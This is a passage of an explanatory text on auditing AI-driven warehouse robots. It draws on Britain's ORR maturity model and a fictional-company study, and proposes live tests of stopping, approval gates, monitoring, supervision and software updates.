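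Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), uses a five-level scale descended from the software model of the 1990s. ORR's *Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3)* has 26 criteria, which companies can plot on a radar chart to compare years. In presentation notes for the 2019 edition, ORR says the model is "not about coming up with an overall score", because a single number doesn't help the discussion with the company. In the chart for Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, seven criteria were higher than the year before and three were lower, declines that an average would have hidden.

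ORR's inspectors judge evidence by its consistency, quantity, quality and currency. For example, they should ask whether poor document control at one small depot is enough evidence to judge thirty much larger ones. ORR also argues for aiming above the legal minimum, because a company that barely complies on a good day will break the law when its managers have a bad one. Year-on-year comparisons need care because ORR expected the stricter 2019 criteria to lower some ratings even where nothing had changed in practice.

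The closest work to these methods for AI is by Surve and colleagues. They wrote records for a fictional mobile-robot company, Meridian Robotics, which had good emergency stops but did not monitor its AI models in service. Its management system left out the wireless network that carried stop commands. The company met 143 of the 159 requirements (89.9%), but only 49 of the 143 corresponding practices (34.3%) reached the "High" assurance category. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% with other thresholds and ways of combining the scores.

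Surve and colleagues added the weaknesses themselves, so these percentages don't describe real companies. The breakdown of the audit questions is more useful. They assigned 127 of the 159 questions to the management system as a whole and only 32 to a specific part of the machine or its supervision. A company could fail all 32 and still meet about 80% of the requirements.

### Assessing the warehouse on both layers

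An assessor could give the warehouse two ratings for each runtime task. The assessor would rate the policy document as absent, Present or Suitable, then use a live test to rate the control as not working, Operating or Effective. This separates policy from operation, as Reuel and colleagues did for companies in general, but bases the runtime rating on the robots' behavior instead of executives' reports.

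| Runtime task | Document to request | Live test | Result that lowers the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying limits | The control contract for the 1.4-metre distance, with its owner and stopping tests | Roll a dummy at walking speed towards a fully loaded robot, on the most slippery floor in use | The robot is still moving half a second after the gap falls below 1.4 metres |
| Approving actions | The register of approved skills, with the rules for each area | Request the test hall's fast carrying mode in a shared aisle, then switch off the gate and try the joystick | The robot moves in either case |
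| Monitoring | The list of alarms, with thresholds and measured false-alarm rates | Cover part of a scanner; separately, dim the lights below the permitted level | The robot keeps its normal speed, or the alarm reaches nobody |
| Stopping partway | The approved exit for each stage of a task | Withdraw permission at random moments, and during the stages known to be awkward | The robot drives on, or leaves a box hanging |
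| Restarting | The rule on who may restart a robot, and after what | Let a robot touch a dummy at low speed | It moves again before anyone has checked it |
| Supervising | The staffing calculation, and the names of those who may stop the fleet | On a night shift, have 50 parked robots call for help at once; later, ask the shift lead to stop the fleet | The queue lasts much longer than calculated, or the software refuses the shift lead |
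| Recording | The list of stored data, with how long the company keeps each type | Pick a stop from the previous day and ask staff to reconstruct it | The gate's decision or the motor data is missing, or the clocks disagree |
| Updating | The change log, with the tests repeated after each change | Ask staff to return one robot to its previous software | The tests are older than the last change, or the robot cannot go back |

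The tests with dummies, covered scanners, dim lights and disabled gates should be run in a closed aisle with nobody in it. The supervision test should be an unannounced drill on a normal shift. By the earlier queue calculation, ten supervisors handling the usual 200 calls an hour would clear 50 extra calls in about 30 minutes. If it takes an hour, either the calls are longer than the company thinks or some of the supervisors are doing something else.

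A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. By the 3/n rule, ten successful stops show only that the failure rate is probably below about 30%. A single failure in ten would be strong evidence of a problem, so it should lower the rating at once, and raising the rating again should require a repair and a longer series of tests. The assessor should also test more than one robot. If 50 of the 1,000 robots have outdated settings, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them 36% of the time. Checksums can verify the settings on every robot, so the settings don't need to be sampled.

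Some failures should rule out a good rating, however well the operator scores elsewhere. For this warehouse, they would be a robot that doesn't stop for a person, a way to bypass the gate, a robot that starts moving again by itself after touching someone, and a shift on which nobody can stop the fleet. Poor records and slow software rollback are serious, but an operator can usually fix them while the robots work under tighter limits.

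Suppose the warehouse does well on everything except two faults from the earlier examples: nobody owns the 1.4-metre limit, and the software blocks the night-shift lead from stopping the fleet. If each of the 16 ratings were worth two points, the warehouse would lose two points for each fault and score 28 out of 32, or 88%.

The company should respond differently to the two lost ratings. It can name an owner for the separation distance within a week, and the robots can keep working in the meantime because the tests show that they stop in time. The night shift should not run the fleet again until someone on that shift can stop the robots.
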